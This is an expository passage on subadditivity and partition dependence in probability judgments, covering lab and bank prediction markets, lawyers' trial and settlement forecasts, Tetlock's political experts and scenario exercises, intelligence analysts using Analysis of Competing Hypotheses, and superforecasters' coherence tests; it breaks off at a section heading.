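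In *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013) looked for this dependence, which they call partition dependence, in four kinds of market.

In the laboratory, 192 people traded contracts on financial, sports and weather events. The researchers divided the possible values of each event into four intervals, then merged the two lowest for one trading group and the two highest for another, leaving each group with three contracts. The Journalist's Resource gives the example of the temperature in Münster, Germany. One group traded separate contracts on 20 to 23.9 degrees Celsius and on 24 degrees or more. Their average closing prices were 0.354 and 0.496, on a scale where 1 means certainty, which together imply an 85.0% probability of at least 20 degrees. The other group traded a single contract on 20 degrees or more,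 priced at 0.707. On average, the combined price of the separate contracts exceeded the price of the single contract by 26.7 percentage points for financial events, 22.9 for sports and 14.9 for weather.

One explanation, which Fox and Clemen suggest in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, is that people start by giving every listed outcome the same probability, called an ignorance prior, and then adjust too little for what they know. This lets us estimate how heavily the laboratory traders relied on the way outcomes were divided into contracts. Suppose each price is a weighted average of one third, the equal share among three contracts, and the traders' own opinion, with weight λ on the equal share. The equal shares then contribute 2λ/3 to the total price of two separate contracts, but only λ/3 to the price of one combined contract. The traders' opinions about the event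 cancel out, so the two separate contracts together cost λ/3 more than the combined one. The observed gaps imply that λ was about 80% for finance, 69% for sports and 45% for weather.

Those fractions assume that the pull towards equal shares caused the whole gap. Some of the gap could instead be ordinary subadditivity, if arbitrage had not yet brought each group's prices down to a total of 1. The gaps are large either way, and largest for financial events, which may be the hardest of the three for a volunteer to forecast. People who know little about the outcomes have little reason to move away from an equal split.

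A longer experiment gave 456 people several weeks to trade on the 2006 basketball playoffs and football World Cup. Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets* reports that some participants traded separate contracts on the Miami Heat winning 4 to 7 games and 8 to 11 games, while others traded a single contract for 4 to 11 games. The separate ranges together again traded as more likely than the combined range. Participants' probability judgments showed the same pattern, with a median total for separate intervals that was 20 percentage points higher than for the matching combined interval in basketball and 15 points higher in football.

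### Markets with professional traders

The participants in both experiments were volunteers, so the more relevant evidence for traders comes from 153 markets that Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs ran on economic statistics. A contract might pay $1 if monthly US employment growth was between 100,000 and 125,000 jobs. Sonnemann and colleagues found that the prices in these markets were useful predictions but were biased towards equal probabilities for every interval.

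That finding is compatible with accurate central forecasts in the same kind of market. The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Macroeconomic Derivatives* reports that the markets' central forecasts were somewhat more accurate than the average survey forecast. Suppose the correct probabilities for five intervals are 5%, 20%, 50%, 20% and 5%, and the prices move a fifth of the way towards equal shares. They become 8%, 20%, 44%, 20% and 8%. The central forecast has not moved, but the market now overstates the chance of each extreme result by more than half, so an accurate central forecast is poor evidence that a market prices unlikely results accurately.

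The evidence from the banks' markets is less direct than the laboratory evidence, because the researchers could not divide the same statistic differently for two groups of professionals. The same is true of their data on horse races, which covered 6.3 million starts from 1992 through 2001. Bettors are known to overrate horses that rarely win, and Sonnemann and colleagues found that they did so more in races with fewer horses, as partition dependence predicts. An equal share of the probability is 20% in a field of five and about 9% in a field of eleven, so a pull towards equal shares raises estimates of a weak horse's chances most in a small field.

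Each of these results has other possible explanations. Bettors might enjoy long odds, for instance, and market prices need not equal traders' beliefs. Mantovani and Filippin point out in *When do prediction markets return average beliefs?* that prices match the average belief only under restrictive conditions. Sonnemann and colleagues argue that no rival theory can explain all four sets of data. The laboratory result is the hardest to explain in another way, because both groups traded under the same rules, so any general gap between prices and beliefs should have affected them alike.

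In the Münster example, a person with access to both groups could have closed the gap through arbitrage, buying the combined contract for 70.7 cents, selling the two separate ones for a total of 85 cents and keeping 14.3 cents with no risk. But the groups traded separately. Real markets often offer only one set of intervals, chosen by the organiser, so the same trade is not available there either. A trader who thinks the extreme intervals are overpriced can sell them, but this is a bet that loses badly if an extreme result occurs. The trader also has to notice the bias and be free of it. The dissertation *Do individual judgment biases diminish in markets?*, which analyses the two experiments and the banks' markets, concludes that the bias can persist even when informed traders have money at stake.

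### Lawyers' forecasts of trials

Nobody can trade against a lawyer's estimate that a client has a 60% chance of winning. Only the lawyer's own second thoughts and, much later, the verdict can correct it. Even verdicts provide limited feedback, because when a case settles, the lawyer never learns who would have won.

Fox and Birke (2002), in *Forecasting Trial Outcomes*, ran six studies of how attorneys judge tort, child custody and antitrust cases. The first three tested whether attorneys' probabilities add up to 100% for two complementary outcomes and to more than 100% for several outcomes. In a custody dispute, for example, an attorney might judge the probabilities that the mother will and will not win sole custody, or might separately judge the probabilities of sole custody for the mother, sole custody for the father and joint custody. Fox and Birke found strong evidence of bias in the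 attorneys' estimates, in a pattern consistent with support theory.

The fourth and fifth studies tested implicit subadditivity, the effect of unpacking an outcome within a single question. For example, "the defendant wins the antitrust case" describes the same outcome as "the defendant wins by dismissal, by verdict or on appeal". Attorneys gave higher probabilities to outcomes described in greater detail. Traders judge clearly defined stock-price ranges, but a lawyer can describe the same result in many ways, and part of an advocate's job is to find the description that makes one side's case look strongest.

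### From probabilities to settlement advice

Fox and Birke's sixth study examined whether attorneys would recommend settling. Their work with attorneys measured both probability judgments and advice, unlike the study in which medical students recommended more head scans after reading a longer list of diagnoses. Attorneys were less inclined to settle when they thought a favourable outcome more likely. They were more likely to recommend rejecting a settlement offer when given a detailed account of the ways the client might win, and more likely to recommend accepting it when given a detailed account of the ways the client might lose.

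A small change in the estimated probability of winning can reverse such advice. Suppose a claimant would receive $200,000 for winning and nothing for losing, and the other side offers $90,000 to settle. Leaving costs aside, a lawyer who puts the chance of winning at 40% values the claim at $80,000 and should recommend accepting the offer. If the lawyer puts the chance at 50%, the claim is worth $100,000 and the lawyer should recommend rejecting the offer.

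When the lawyers on both sides overrate their chances, settlement can become impossible. Suppose $200,000 is at stake and a trial would cost each side $15,000. If both lawyers give the claimant a 50% chance, the claimant should accept anything above $85,000 and the defendant should pay anything up to $115,000. If each lawyer gives their own client a 55% chance, the range shrinks to between $95,000 and $105,000. If each says 60%, the claimant wants at least $105,000 and the defendant will pay at most $95,000, so they can't settle. In general, no deal is possible when the excess of the two probabilities' sum over 100%, multiplied by the amount at stake, is larger than the combined cost of the trial.

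Binary complementarity implies that when two opposing lawyers answer the same plainly worded question, their probabilities of winning should not sum to much more than 100%. But opposing lawyers rarely work from the same description of the case. The claimant's lawyer has spent months on the separate grounds for liability and the defendant's lawyer on the separate defences, so each has unpacked one side of the case and left the other packed.

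Lawyers overrate their chances in practice, though not necessarily because of subadditivity. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues surveyed 481 American lawyers with cases due for trial within six to twelve months. They asked each lawyer for the minimum result that would count as a win and the probability of achieving it. According to UC Irvine's *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*, 44% of the results fell short of the lawyers' goals, 32% matched them and 24% exceeded them. Lawyers who were 86% to 100% confident reached their goals only 70% of the time.

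Those lawyers may have neglected the many ways a case can go wrong, which the question did not list separately. They may also have been thinking wishfully, or been slow to doubt a case they had chosen to take. The survey cannot distinguish these explanations. Fox and Birke's settlement result helps more, because support theory explains why a fuller list of the ways to lose should make settlement more attractive, while wishful thinking should push a lawyer towards optimism however the case is described.

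Breaking a legal claim into parts can make it look weaker when every part must be proved. In a typical negligence claim, the claimant has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it and that the breach caused the harm. If lawyers overestimate the chance that all such steps succeed, as the doctors in the survey by Arkes and colleagues did, the claim will look weaker when they judge each step separately and multiply the probabilities. The same claim will tend to look stronger when they divide it into alternative grounds for liability, any one of which would be enough.

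## Political experts imagining alternative outcomes

Nobody can tell a historian how close the world came to nuclear war in 1962, whereas a lawyer who overestimates the chance of winning a case may later learn the verdict. The main check on the historian's judgment is whether it agrees with the historian's other judgments. Political experts also depend on imagined alternatives more than doctors or traders do. Explaining why a crisis ended peacefully involves a view of what else could have happened, and advising a government involves comparing possible futures.

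The psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow questioned scholars of international relations, security and history about the past. Tetlock also questioned political experts about the future for a book published in 2005.

Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, studied how far experts accept that history could have gone differently. A covering law is a general rule used to explain particular events, such as the rule that nuclear powers avoid war with each other because both would be destroyed. Experts who were strongly committed to such a law, and who liked firm explanations, more often rejected the idea that a past event had nearly turned out otherwise. But many experts surprised themselves when encouraged to work through particular what-if scenarios. Three experiments measured how this exercise affected the probabilities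 they assigned.

### Peace or war in October 1962

The first experiment concerned the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and the Soviet Union withdrew them after a standoff. Experts judged how likely a peaceful ending and a war had each been as things stood during the crisis.

When the same expert judged the probabilities of peace and war in succession, the two added up to roughly 100%. Tetlock and Lebow also compared groups that had answered different questions first, so that nobody could adjust an answer about war to fit an earlier answer about peace. The total across these groups was clearly higher.

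The missile crisis result conflicts with support theory, which predicts that binary complementarity holds whether one person or two groups give the answers. Binary complementarity did hold for the Toronto medical students who judged survival and death. The missile crisis result fits the simpler idea that people overestimate the probability of whatever outcome a question names.

Tetlock and Lebow attribute the conflict to the different causal intuitions that the two questions call up. Experts asked about peace think of reasons why the leaders on both sides pulled back, while experts asked about war think of moments when the leaders might have lost control, such as the shooting down of an American spy plane over Cuba on 27 October. The medical students had only one short written case to draw on, so they considered the same few facts for both questions. Cold War scholars have read a great deal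 about both the reasons for peace and the risks of war, and the wording of the question influences which of these they recall.

The revision by Idson and colleagues can describe the result because it lets the focal hypothesis and its alternative carry different weights. Suppose the evidence for peace is three times as strong as the evidence for war, but experts give the outcome they are not asked about only 60% of its support. An expert asked about peace then answers 3 / (3 + 0.6 × 1), or 83%, and an expert asked about war answers 1 / (1 + 0.6 × 3), or 36%. These add up to 119%, whereas an expert who weighed both sides fully would say 75% and 25%.

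The lower total from experts who judged both outcomes in succession suggests that people can keep two probabilities roughly consistent when they see them together. It does not show which one they adjusted or whether it was the right one to adjust.

### Splitting the alternatives

The second experiment made this consistency harder to maintain. Some experts judged the violent endings of the missile crisis as a single category, while others split them into six subsets and judged each one. Tetlock and Lebow compared open-minded experts with those who preferred firm explanations. A third experiment repeated the design with a much larger question, the rise of the West to global dominance. Alternatives include a world dominated by China, by the Islamic powers, or by no region.

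Splitting the alternatives pushed the total probabilities further above 100%, especially for the open-minded experts. Tetlock and Lebow concluded that the more effort experts put into exploring alternative histories, the more likely they are to assign too much probability to too many of them. The same pattern appeared on an unrelated topic, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

Small errors can add up to a large excess. If an expert's estimate of peace stayed the same, five extra percentage points on each of the six violent endings would raise the total by 30 points. Five points is well within the uncertainty of any one of these judgments, so an expert who reviewed the answers one by one would find nothing to object to.

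The experts who preferred firm explanations were less affected, probably because a general rule offers some protection. Someone who thinks that nuclear deterrence ruled out a war can apply that objection to all six violent endings and give each a very low probability. Someone without such a rule has to judge each ending on its details, and can usually find some way it might have happened.

### The futures of Canada and Japan

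Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* turned from judgments about the past to forecasts, which can eventually be checked against events. *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007) reports that he recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends, and had collected 82,361 forecasts from them by 2003. The experts did little better, if at all, than informed people from outside the field, and simple statistical rules did at least as well as either group.

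The better forecasters did differ from the others in how they thought. Tetlock described the difference with two labels borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs know one big thing and interpret the world through it, while foxes know many small things, distrust grand theories and combine ideas from different sources. Foxes made more accurate forecasts than hedgehogs. The experts who preferred firm explanations in the earlier experiments resemble hedgehogs, and the open-minded ones resemble foxes. In Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner use "hedgehog" as shorthand for the style of thinking associated with the worst predictions.

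Foxes lost this advantage when Tetlock asked some of his experts to imagine scenarios. Scenario planning is a common consulting technique in which clients write detailed stories about several possible futures, partly to become less sure of the one they expect. Tetlock's scenarios were about the possible breakup of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy.

Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, describes the Canadian exercise, which took place while Quebec's separatists were seeking independence. When the experts first judged the basic question, their probabilities added up to 100%. The exercise then divided the possible futures into many branches, which combined the separatist party's election results, the outcome of a referendum, economic downturns and the bitterness of the dispute. The experts' probabilities for these branches added up to 158% on average. The total for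 foxes was 209%, so the remaining experts must have averaged well below 158%.

Tschoegl and Armstrong report that the exercise led more foxes than hedgehogs to give probabilities that added up to more than 100%. The two groups therefore differed in how many people made the error as well as in its size, which makes it less likely that the 209% average came from a few people with very high totals.

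The effect was stronger in people who knew the subject well. The economist Bryan Caplan, describing the exercise on Econlib, writes that foxes who specialised in the topic were the most affected. LeCompte, in a chapter-by-chapter review that shares the book's title, *Expert Political Judgment*, also reports that imagining a scenario raised its apparent likelihood more for experts than for "dilettantes", Tetlock's word for well-informed people working outside their own specialty. Koehler and colleagues' enhancement effect would predict this. A specialist in Canadian politics knows facts that support each branch, such as how far Alberta's interests differ from Ontario's, and these can raise the judged probability of one branch without lowering that of another.

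Unlike the lists in the medical studies, the scenarios also had a plot. LeCompte notes that the effect grew as a scenario became more detailed. Redden and Frederick, however, found that some unpacked descriptions seemed less likely because they were harder to take in. A story may avoid this problem because each event leads to the next, which makes a long description easy to follow. Added detail would then make the scenario seem more likely, even though each added condition makes it less probable. The same applies to detailed scenarios of catastrophe caused by AI.

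### What happened to accuracy

Probabilities that add up to 158% do not by themselves show that an expert's forecasts got worse, since every probability might have risen by the same proportion. In that case, dividing each one by 1.58 would restore the original forecast.

LeCompte reports that the effect was larger for scenarios of change than for scenarios in which things stayed as they were. Canada could break up in many ways but stay together in fewer distinct ways, so a list of scenarios includes more that involve change. Suppose an expert starts with an 85% chance that Canada stays together and a 15% chance that it breaks up. After the exercise, the expert assigns 90% to the scenarios in which it stays together and 68% to those in which it breaks up, a total of 158%. Rescaling these to total 100% gives 57% and 43%, which nearly triples the original probability of a breakup.

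Something similar happened to Tetlock's foxes. Collins reports that their rescaled probabilities did not return to their starting values, and that branching followed by rescaling reduced their accuracy to the hedgehogs' level. Caplan likewise says the exercise led people to raise their probabilities for events that did not happen. The Oscar experiment by Brenner and Koehler showed that making answers add up to 100% does not undo the discounting, and the Canadian exercise showed that the remaining distortion can make a forecast less accurate.

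LeCompte is more cautious than Caplan and describes the evidence of lower accuracy as limited. This caution is justified because the exercises covered only two subjects, and all the forecasts, however many people made them, depended on the same few events. In the referendum of October 1995, Quebec voted against independence by 50.6% to 49.4%. If a few tens of thousands of voters had changed sides, the experts who had raised their estimates of a breakup might have looked perceptive. The incoherence doesn't depend on the result, since probabilities totaling 158% are wrong whatever happens.

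The much larger set of ordinary forecasts also suggests that the scenarios pushed judgments in the wrong direction. LeCompte summarises Tetlock's finding that forecasters generally gave too much probability to change and too little to the status quo, and that this error was larger for experts than for dilettantes. An exercise that makes change seem likelier would tend to increase this error.

### Why the better forecasters were more vulnerable

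Foxes seem to be vulnerable because of the same habits that make them accurate. When events surprised them, foxes shifted their beliefs by 59% of the amount prescribed by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, while hedgehogs shifted theirs by only 19%. Foxes also gave more weight to arguments against their own view. Questions in the main study had three possible outcomes, such as a government strengthening, keeping or losing its position, and experts had to divide ten points among them. A fox who found support for one outcome could therefore add points to it only by taking them from the others.

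The scenario exercise removed that limit and gave experts many more possibilities to consider. A fox who takes each one seriously and raises its probability a little ends up with probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Hedgehogs dismissed the unfamiliar scenarios, which kept their totals closer to 100%. Their dismissals were not well reasoned, and in other settings the same reflex made them slow to learn from mistakes.

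According to LeCompte, when the researchers pointed out the problem, hedgehogs tended to go back to their forecasts from before the exercise, while foxes moved towards the proportions they had given during it. The foxes were acting as if they had learned something from the scenarios. This would have been reasonable if the exercise had told them new facts about Canada or reminded them of serious possibilities they had missed. But a scenario is not evidence that the events in it will happen, and specialists in Canadian politics had presumably thought about a divided Canada before.

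An expert's record on ordinary questions is a weak guarantee of good judgment on a long list of scenarios. In Tetlock's exercises, probability totals were largest when open-minded experts with good forecasting records considered every way an event might happen, which is the approach someone seeking reliable estimates would naturally take.

Superforecasters, whom researchers selected for their exceptional accuracy in a series of forecasting tournaments, might also be prone to subadditivity because of how they think about chance. In a master class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock said that many people sense that some things in their lives, such as whom they married, were fated. He said superforecasters found this idea absurd and accepted that they could easily have married somebody else. In the experiments on history, participants with this attitude to chance tended to give probabilities with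 higher totals. Superforecasters may not make the same error, however, because they may also be better at arithmetic or at checking their own answers. Researchers have tested their coherence directly.

Averaging several people's estimates, which usually improves forecasts, would not solve the problem. Collins reports that the hedgehogs' average forecast was more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs, because an extreme optimist and an extreme pessimist cancel each other out. The foxes' average forecast was more accurate than about 70% of individual foxes. In the scenario exercise, the errors mostly went upward, so averaging would not cancel most of them out, and the figures of 158% and 209% were already averages.

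### When imagining alternatives helps

Tetlock and Lebow did not conclude that experts should stop imagining alternatives. People who know how something turned out tend to think they would have expected it, a mistake called hindsight bias. It leads them to underrate how uncertain a past situation was and to remember their forecasts as better than they were. An expert who knows the missile crisis ended peacefully will tend to overrate how likely peace was at the time. Listing the ways it could have ended in war works against this by adding support to the outcomes that hindsight makes people neglect.

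Tetlock also had the forecasts that experts made before the outcome was known, so he could measure their hindsight bias. LeCompte reports that scenario exercises about the conditions that had actually existed moved both foxes' and hedgehogs' memories part of the way back towards their original forecasts. When the experts invented alternative histories, their probabilities again added up to well over 100%, and foxes' totals were higher than hedgehogs'. In the class published by Edge, Tetlock likewise warned that scenarios can give "too much probability to too many possibilities", but recommended imagining alternatives to the past to recover one's earlier uncertainty.

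Whether unpacking improves a judgment depends on which error the person starts with. Experts judging past events tend to overestimate how likely the actual outcome was, so unpacking the alternatives moves their judgments in the right direction, at least at first. When experts make forecasts, they have no known outcome to overestimate, and those in Tetlock's study already expected too much change.

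Even for past events, the correction can go too far, and experts can't tell from the total alone where to stop. The illustrative experts above gave peace 83% and war 36%. Hindsight bias may have raised the first number, and vivid thoughts of war may have raised the second. Lowering either number or both could bring the total to 100%, with war anywhere from 17% to 36%. Tetlock and Lebow define good judgment as a reflective equilibrium, in which experts go back and forth between their intuitions about the two questions and adjust both until they agree. An expert would answer "how likely was peace?" and "how likely was war?" separately, notice that the answers add up to more than 100%, and then ask which one rests on better evidence. The excess is a reason to reconsider, but the expert still needs evidence to decide which number to change.

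Later forecasting research kept the scenarios but constrained their total probability. The Good Judgment Project, the research team that identified the superforecasters, trained some volunteers to develop scenarios. According to Collins in *Better forecasting*, this training covered exploring assumptions, considering best and worst cases, and making sure that all the options added up to 100%. The project's training took less than an hour a year and improved forecasts, which Collins calls a rare exception among attempts to train people out of their biases. Because the scenario training taught several things at once, its effect cannot be credited to the rule about totals. Scoblic and Tetlock (2021), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, proposed combining the imagined futures of scenario planning with explicit probabilities for each.

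Evidence from people who use scenarios in their work remains thin. Phadnis (2017) found only three experiments on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgment, all with students. Two tested its effect on confidence and reached opposite conclusions. The third found that scenarios reduced framing bias, the tendency to decide differently when the same choice is worded differently. This bias is closely related to the dependence on descriptions that produces subadditivity. Tetlock's exercises used specialists, and considering more scenarios made their judgments depend more on how the possibilities were described.

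## Intelligence analysts and superforecasters on tests of coherence

Like the political experts in Tetlock's studies, intelligence analysts weigh several explanations of a situation that nobody can fully observe. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which critics blamed partly on intelligence failures, a 2004 law required American agencies to use structured analytic techniques, which are meant to make this weighing more systematic. Britain and other Western countries made similar reforms.

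Richards Heuer of the Central Intelligence Agency devised one of the best-known techniques, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. The analyst makes a table with the rival hypotheses as columns and the items of evidence as rows, and rates how consistent each item is with each hypothesis. Only ratings that count against a hypothesis go into its score, and the hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks as most likely.

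In theory, this should correct subadditivity. The analyst has to name every hypothesis and consider each one against the same evidence, so no hypothesis should lose support by being left in a residual category.

### Which tribe the detainee belongs to

Researchers tested the technique on 50 British intelligence analysts. A randomly chosen half took a training course in it and then had to apply it to a written case. The other half worked on the case however they liked and took the course afterwards.

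The case concerned a detainee from Zuma, a fictitious region with four tribes that made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. Two of the tribes were friendly and two were hostile. The analysts read which of 12 characteristics the detainee had, such as speaking a certain language or having a job, and how common each characteristic was in each tribe. Each analyst then gave the probability that the detainee belonged to each tribe, that he was friendly, and that he was hostile, in that order.

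| | Analysts working freely | Analysts using the technique |
|---|---|---|
| Total for the four tribes | 154% | 177% |
| Total for "friendly" and "hostile" | 98% | 95% |
| Average error for each tribe | 21 points | 26 points |

Both totals for the tribes are far above 100%, with 95% confidence intervals of 133% to 176% and 156% to 197%. With only 25 analysts in each group, the gap between the totals could be due to chance (p = 0.13). The experiment therefore shows that the technique failed to help, but gives only weak evidence that it did harm.

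The excess is similar in size to that found among physicians. If the four tribes had equal support, support theory's formula gives a weight on the residual of about 0.53 for the analysts working freely and 0.42 for those using the technique. The same calculation gives 0.48 for the Tel Aviv physicians who judged the prognosis of a heart patient.

The totals for "friendly" and "hostile" did not differ significantly from 100%, consistent with binary complementarity. Unlike in the medical experiments, the same people answered both the two-way and the four-way question, on a single page. The analysts also gave the four tribe probabilities one after another, which makes it easier to notice that they add up to more than 100%. The researchers therefore expected even larger totals in real intelligence work, where related judgments may be far apart.

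Unpacking may not be the only cause. The analysts saw percentages for every tribe, many of them high (90% of one tribe practised a religion, for example), but none for the friendly and hostile categories. An analyst who treated a good match with a tribe's description as a high probability of belonging to it would have inflated all four tribe judgments, but would have had no ready figures for making the same mistake with the friendly and hostile categories.

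The analysts had worked in the job for an average of only 14 months, and most were in their twenties. The case was also much tidier than real intelligence, which rarely comes with exact frequencies and a complete list of hypotheses. Analysts who used the technique ranked the tribes no better than the others did, which matters because defenders might say the technique is meant to rank hypotheses, not to produce probabilities. Their ratings of how informative each characteristic was correlated 0.68 with the correct values, compared with 0.17 for the other group, but this knowledge did not make their probabilities more accurate.

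### When there are only two hypotheses

Analysts' totals can also fall below 100%. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, gave 43 trainees at a Canadian military intelligence school eight problems about strangers who each belonged to one of two equally large groups. The trainees learned whether a stranger had some attribute, such as smoking, and how common it was in each group. Their probabilities for the two groups added up to 91% on average. (Mandel calls such totals "subadditive", reversing the usual terms.)

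Part of the shortfall seems to come from confusing two probabilities. Suppose 42% of Group A and 2% of Group B smoke, and the stranger smokes. The chance that the stranger comes from Group A is 42 / (42 + 2), or about 95%. Someone who mistakes the share of Group A who smoke for the chance that a smoker comes from Group A will answer 42%, then 2% for Group B, for a total of 44%. The trainees' totals averaged 83% on problems where this mistake would produce a total below 100%, and 99% on problems where it would produce a total above 100%, so the mistake explains only some of the pattern.

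Mandel then taught the trainees to turn percentages into counts of people and arrange them in a tree diagram, and told them that the two answers must add up to 100%. On a new set of problems the average total was 99%. The share of trainees whose totals were right on every problem rose from 54% to 83%, leaving out three who had often answered 50% to both questions and so reached 100% by accident. The trainees took the second test straight after the lesson, so the result shows that analysts can learn the rule but doesn't show whether they keep applying it at work. More senior trainees had done no better than junior ones.

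Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, found that people's probabilities for two hypotheses totalled more than 100%. Both researchers had worked on the tribe experiment, and they wanted evidence closer to what analysts receive. The sample was 227 Canadian graduates from an online survey panel, not analysts. The participants imagined themselves working for a law enforcement agency and judged whether each of six graffiti suspects was a gang member or a street artist. The evidence came from a background check, which made one answer "likely" or "highly likely", and from two informants rated for reliability and credibility on a scale used by NATO.

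The participants judged the two probabilities on separate pages, with no reminder that they should add up to 100%. The totals averaged 113% for the cases with the weakest evidence overall, 118% for those in the middle and 121% for those with the strongest. Using the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses did not change the totals. They conflict with binary complementarity, as the answers about the Cuban missile crisis did when different groups judged peace and war. But they rise with the strength of the evidence, an enhancement effect that support theory predicts for longer lists of hypotheses.

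Participants seem to have given weak evidence too much weight. Before the cases began, each had estimated the reliability of each kind of informant. Among those who used the technique, a report from an informant they had judged no better than a coin flip still moved the ratings about 30% as much as one from a perfectly reliable source. If people give some credit to every report, two contradictory reports will raise the ratings of both hypotheses, although they should leave the total unchanged.

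Karvetski and Mandel also describe an experiment in which mock analysts judged three hypotheses before and after using the technique, and the analysts' judgments were less coherent afterwards. Karvetski and Mandel note that the technique has no step for stating probabilities or checking their total. Analysts list the alternatives, but they can judge one hypothesis more likely without judging any other less likely.

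### What rescaling corrects

Unlike the studies of diagnoses and Cold War history, the tribe experiment had correct answers to compare with the analysts' judgments. The analysts had read exact frequencies, so the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities with Bayes' theorem, assuming that the 12 characteristics were independent of one another within each tribe. These probabilities were 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%. The researchers could then measure how much of the analysts' error came from giving probabilities that added up to more than 100%.

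An analyst might give the four tribes 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, which total 120%. The researchers replaced such numbers with the nearest set that adds up to 100%, here by taking five points off each to leave 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. Across the 50 analysts, this correction reduced the average error from 23 percentage points to 15, a cut of 35%. Dividing each number by the total instead reduced it to 13 points. Correcting each analyst's numbers and then averaging them across all 50 analysts reduced the error to 9 points, a cut of 61%.

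Some of this gain was inevitable because the correct probabilities add up to 100%. Moving an incoherent set of judgments to the nearest coherent set therefore always brings it closer to the correct probabilities, at least when distance is measured by squared differences. Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, mention this guarantee as a reason to correct judgments before doing anything else with them. When the researchers replaced the analysts' answers with random numbers, the same correction reduced the error from 33 points to 21, about the same proportion as for the analysts.

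The 35% cut therefore shows that much of the analysts' error came from probabilities that were too high overall, but not that their answers contained hidden knowledge. This excess accounted for about half of the error among the analysts working freely and almost three quarters among those using the technique. The friendly and hostile totals were close to 100%, so the excess came from the judgments of the separate tribes, which were too high by an average of 14 points in one group and 19 in the other.

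The analysts still judged the case poorly after their totals were corrected. Giving each tribe 25%, regardless of the evidence, would have produced an average error of 13.5 points, slightly less than the typical analyst's after the first kind of correction. The analysts put the tribes in nearly random order, with an average rank correlation of less than 0.3 with the right answers. Averaging several analysts' estimates improved the order because their mistakes partly cancelled out, whereas averaging random numbers did not improve it. Groups of three analysts achieved most of the reduction in error.

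The graffiti study also shows an error that rescaling does not correct. After Karvetski and Mandel adjusted each pair of answers to total 100%, the probabilities were on average 13 points away from 50%. The participants' own estimates of the evidence's reliability implied an average distance of 33 points. Although their original answers totalled more than 100%, the participants had given too little probability to the hypothesis that the evidence favoured.

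Correcting the analysts' inflated probabilities made them more accurate. In the Canadian exercise, the foxes' rescaled probabilities were less accurate than the forecasts they had made before the exercise. The two results do not conflict, because they compare the adjusted probabilities with different baselines.

Rescaling also requires a known total. The detainee had to belong to one of the four tribes, so the tribes' probabilities had to add up to 100%. The probabilities of the different ways a dam might fail have no known total, because the dam may not fail at all. Rescaling them requires a separate estimate of the chance that the dam fails, which the forecaster must trust more than the sum of the individual probabilities.

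### How superforecasters score

Superforecasters are an obvious choice for estimating the probability of an unprecedented event, and researchers have asked them about AI catastrophe. The research arm of the American intelligence agencies sponsored the tournaments that identified them, and each year the organisers grouped the most accurate 2% of participants into teams. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, cite a comparison in which superforecasters did about 30% better than American intelligence analysts on the same questions.

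Mellers and colleagues ran two online surveys, six months apart, to find out whether people who are accurate are also coherent. The participants were superforecasters, regular forecasters from the same tournaments and undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania. The regular forecasters had worked alone and had no training in probability. The first survey had 173 superforecasters, 75 regular forecasters and 92 undergraduates, and the second had 67, 90 and 186. The table shows the percentage in each group who gave the correct answer, with the five problems from the second survey at the bottom.

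| Task | Superforecasters | Regular forecasters | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the two facts that help identify who sent a message | 41% | 36% | 32% |
| Choose the more informative of two medical tests | 77% | 63% | 54% |
| Refuse a test that could not change the treatment | 71% | 63% | 38% |
| Probability that an engine part is cracked | 46% | 19% | 6% |
| Probability that a ball came from a certain urn | 34% | 13% | 5% |
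| Probability of breast cancer after a positive scan | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Probability that a cookie came from a certain jar | 55% | 28% | 28% |
| Probability of HIV after a positive test | 78% | 49% | 44% |

In the message task, participants had intercepted a message in a certain code and had to work out which of two teams had sent it. Knowing how often the Red Team uses the code is useless without knowing how often the Blue Team does, so the right choice was to look up the same fact for both teams. Random guessing would succeed a third of the time. The superforecasters did only slightly better, and the differences between the groups were not significant.

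The five problems in the second survey require Bayes' theorem. In the cookie problem, one jar holds 30 plain cookies and 10 with chocolate chips, and another holds 20 of each. Fred picks a jar at random and draws a plain cookie. The probability that it came from the first jar is 30 / (30 + 20), or 60%. Superforecasters were significantly more likely than either of the other groups to get each problem right, but most of them got the engine, urn and cancer problems wrong. Superforecasters who got a problem wrong missed by about as much as others who got it wrong. On the cancer problem, they missed by an average of 44 points, compared with 47 for the undergraduates who got it wrong.

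None of the eight tasks tested subadditivity. No participant judged the probability of both an event and its parts, or gave separate probabilities to three or more possibilities that should add up to 100%. Later papers, including the one by Collins and colleagues, cite this study as evidence that superforecasters are more coherent than other people. That is true of the problems in the table, but the study doesn't show whether a superforecaster's probabilities for a long list of possibilities would add up to 100%.

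There is some reason to expect that they would come closer to additivity than most people. People who fail the cancer problem often overlook the healthy women who also test positive, which resembles discounting a residual. But the problem states how many healthy women test positive, so the solver only has to use the number. Someone judging one item on a list has to think of the alternatives and weigh them without any figures or any hint that they matter.

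In the surveys, skill at one kind of judgment was also only weakly related to skill at others. Mellers and colleagues measured two other skills using phrases such as "likely" and "almost impossible": how narrow a range of numbers a person attached to each phrase, and how far apart the person placed the most extreme phrases. The correlations between these skills and the coherence scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.25.

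### Whether coherent judges are accurate

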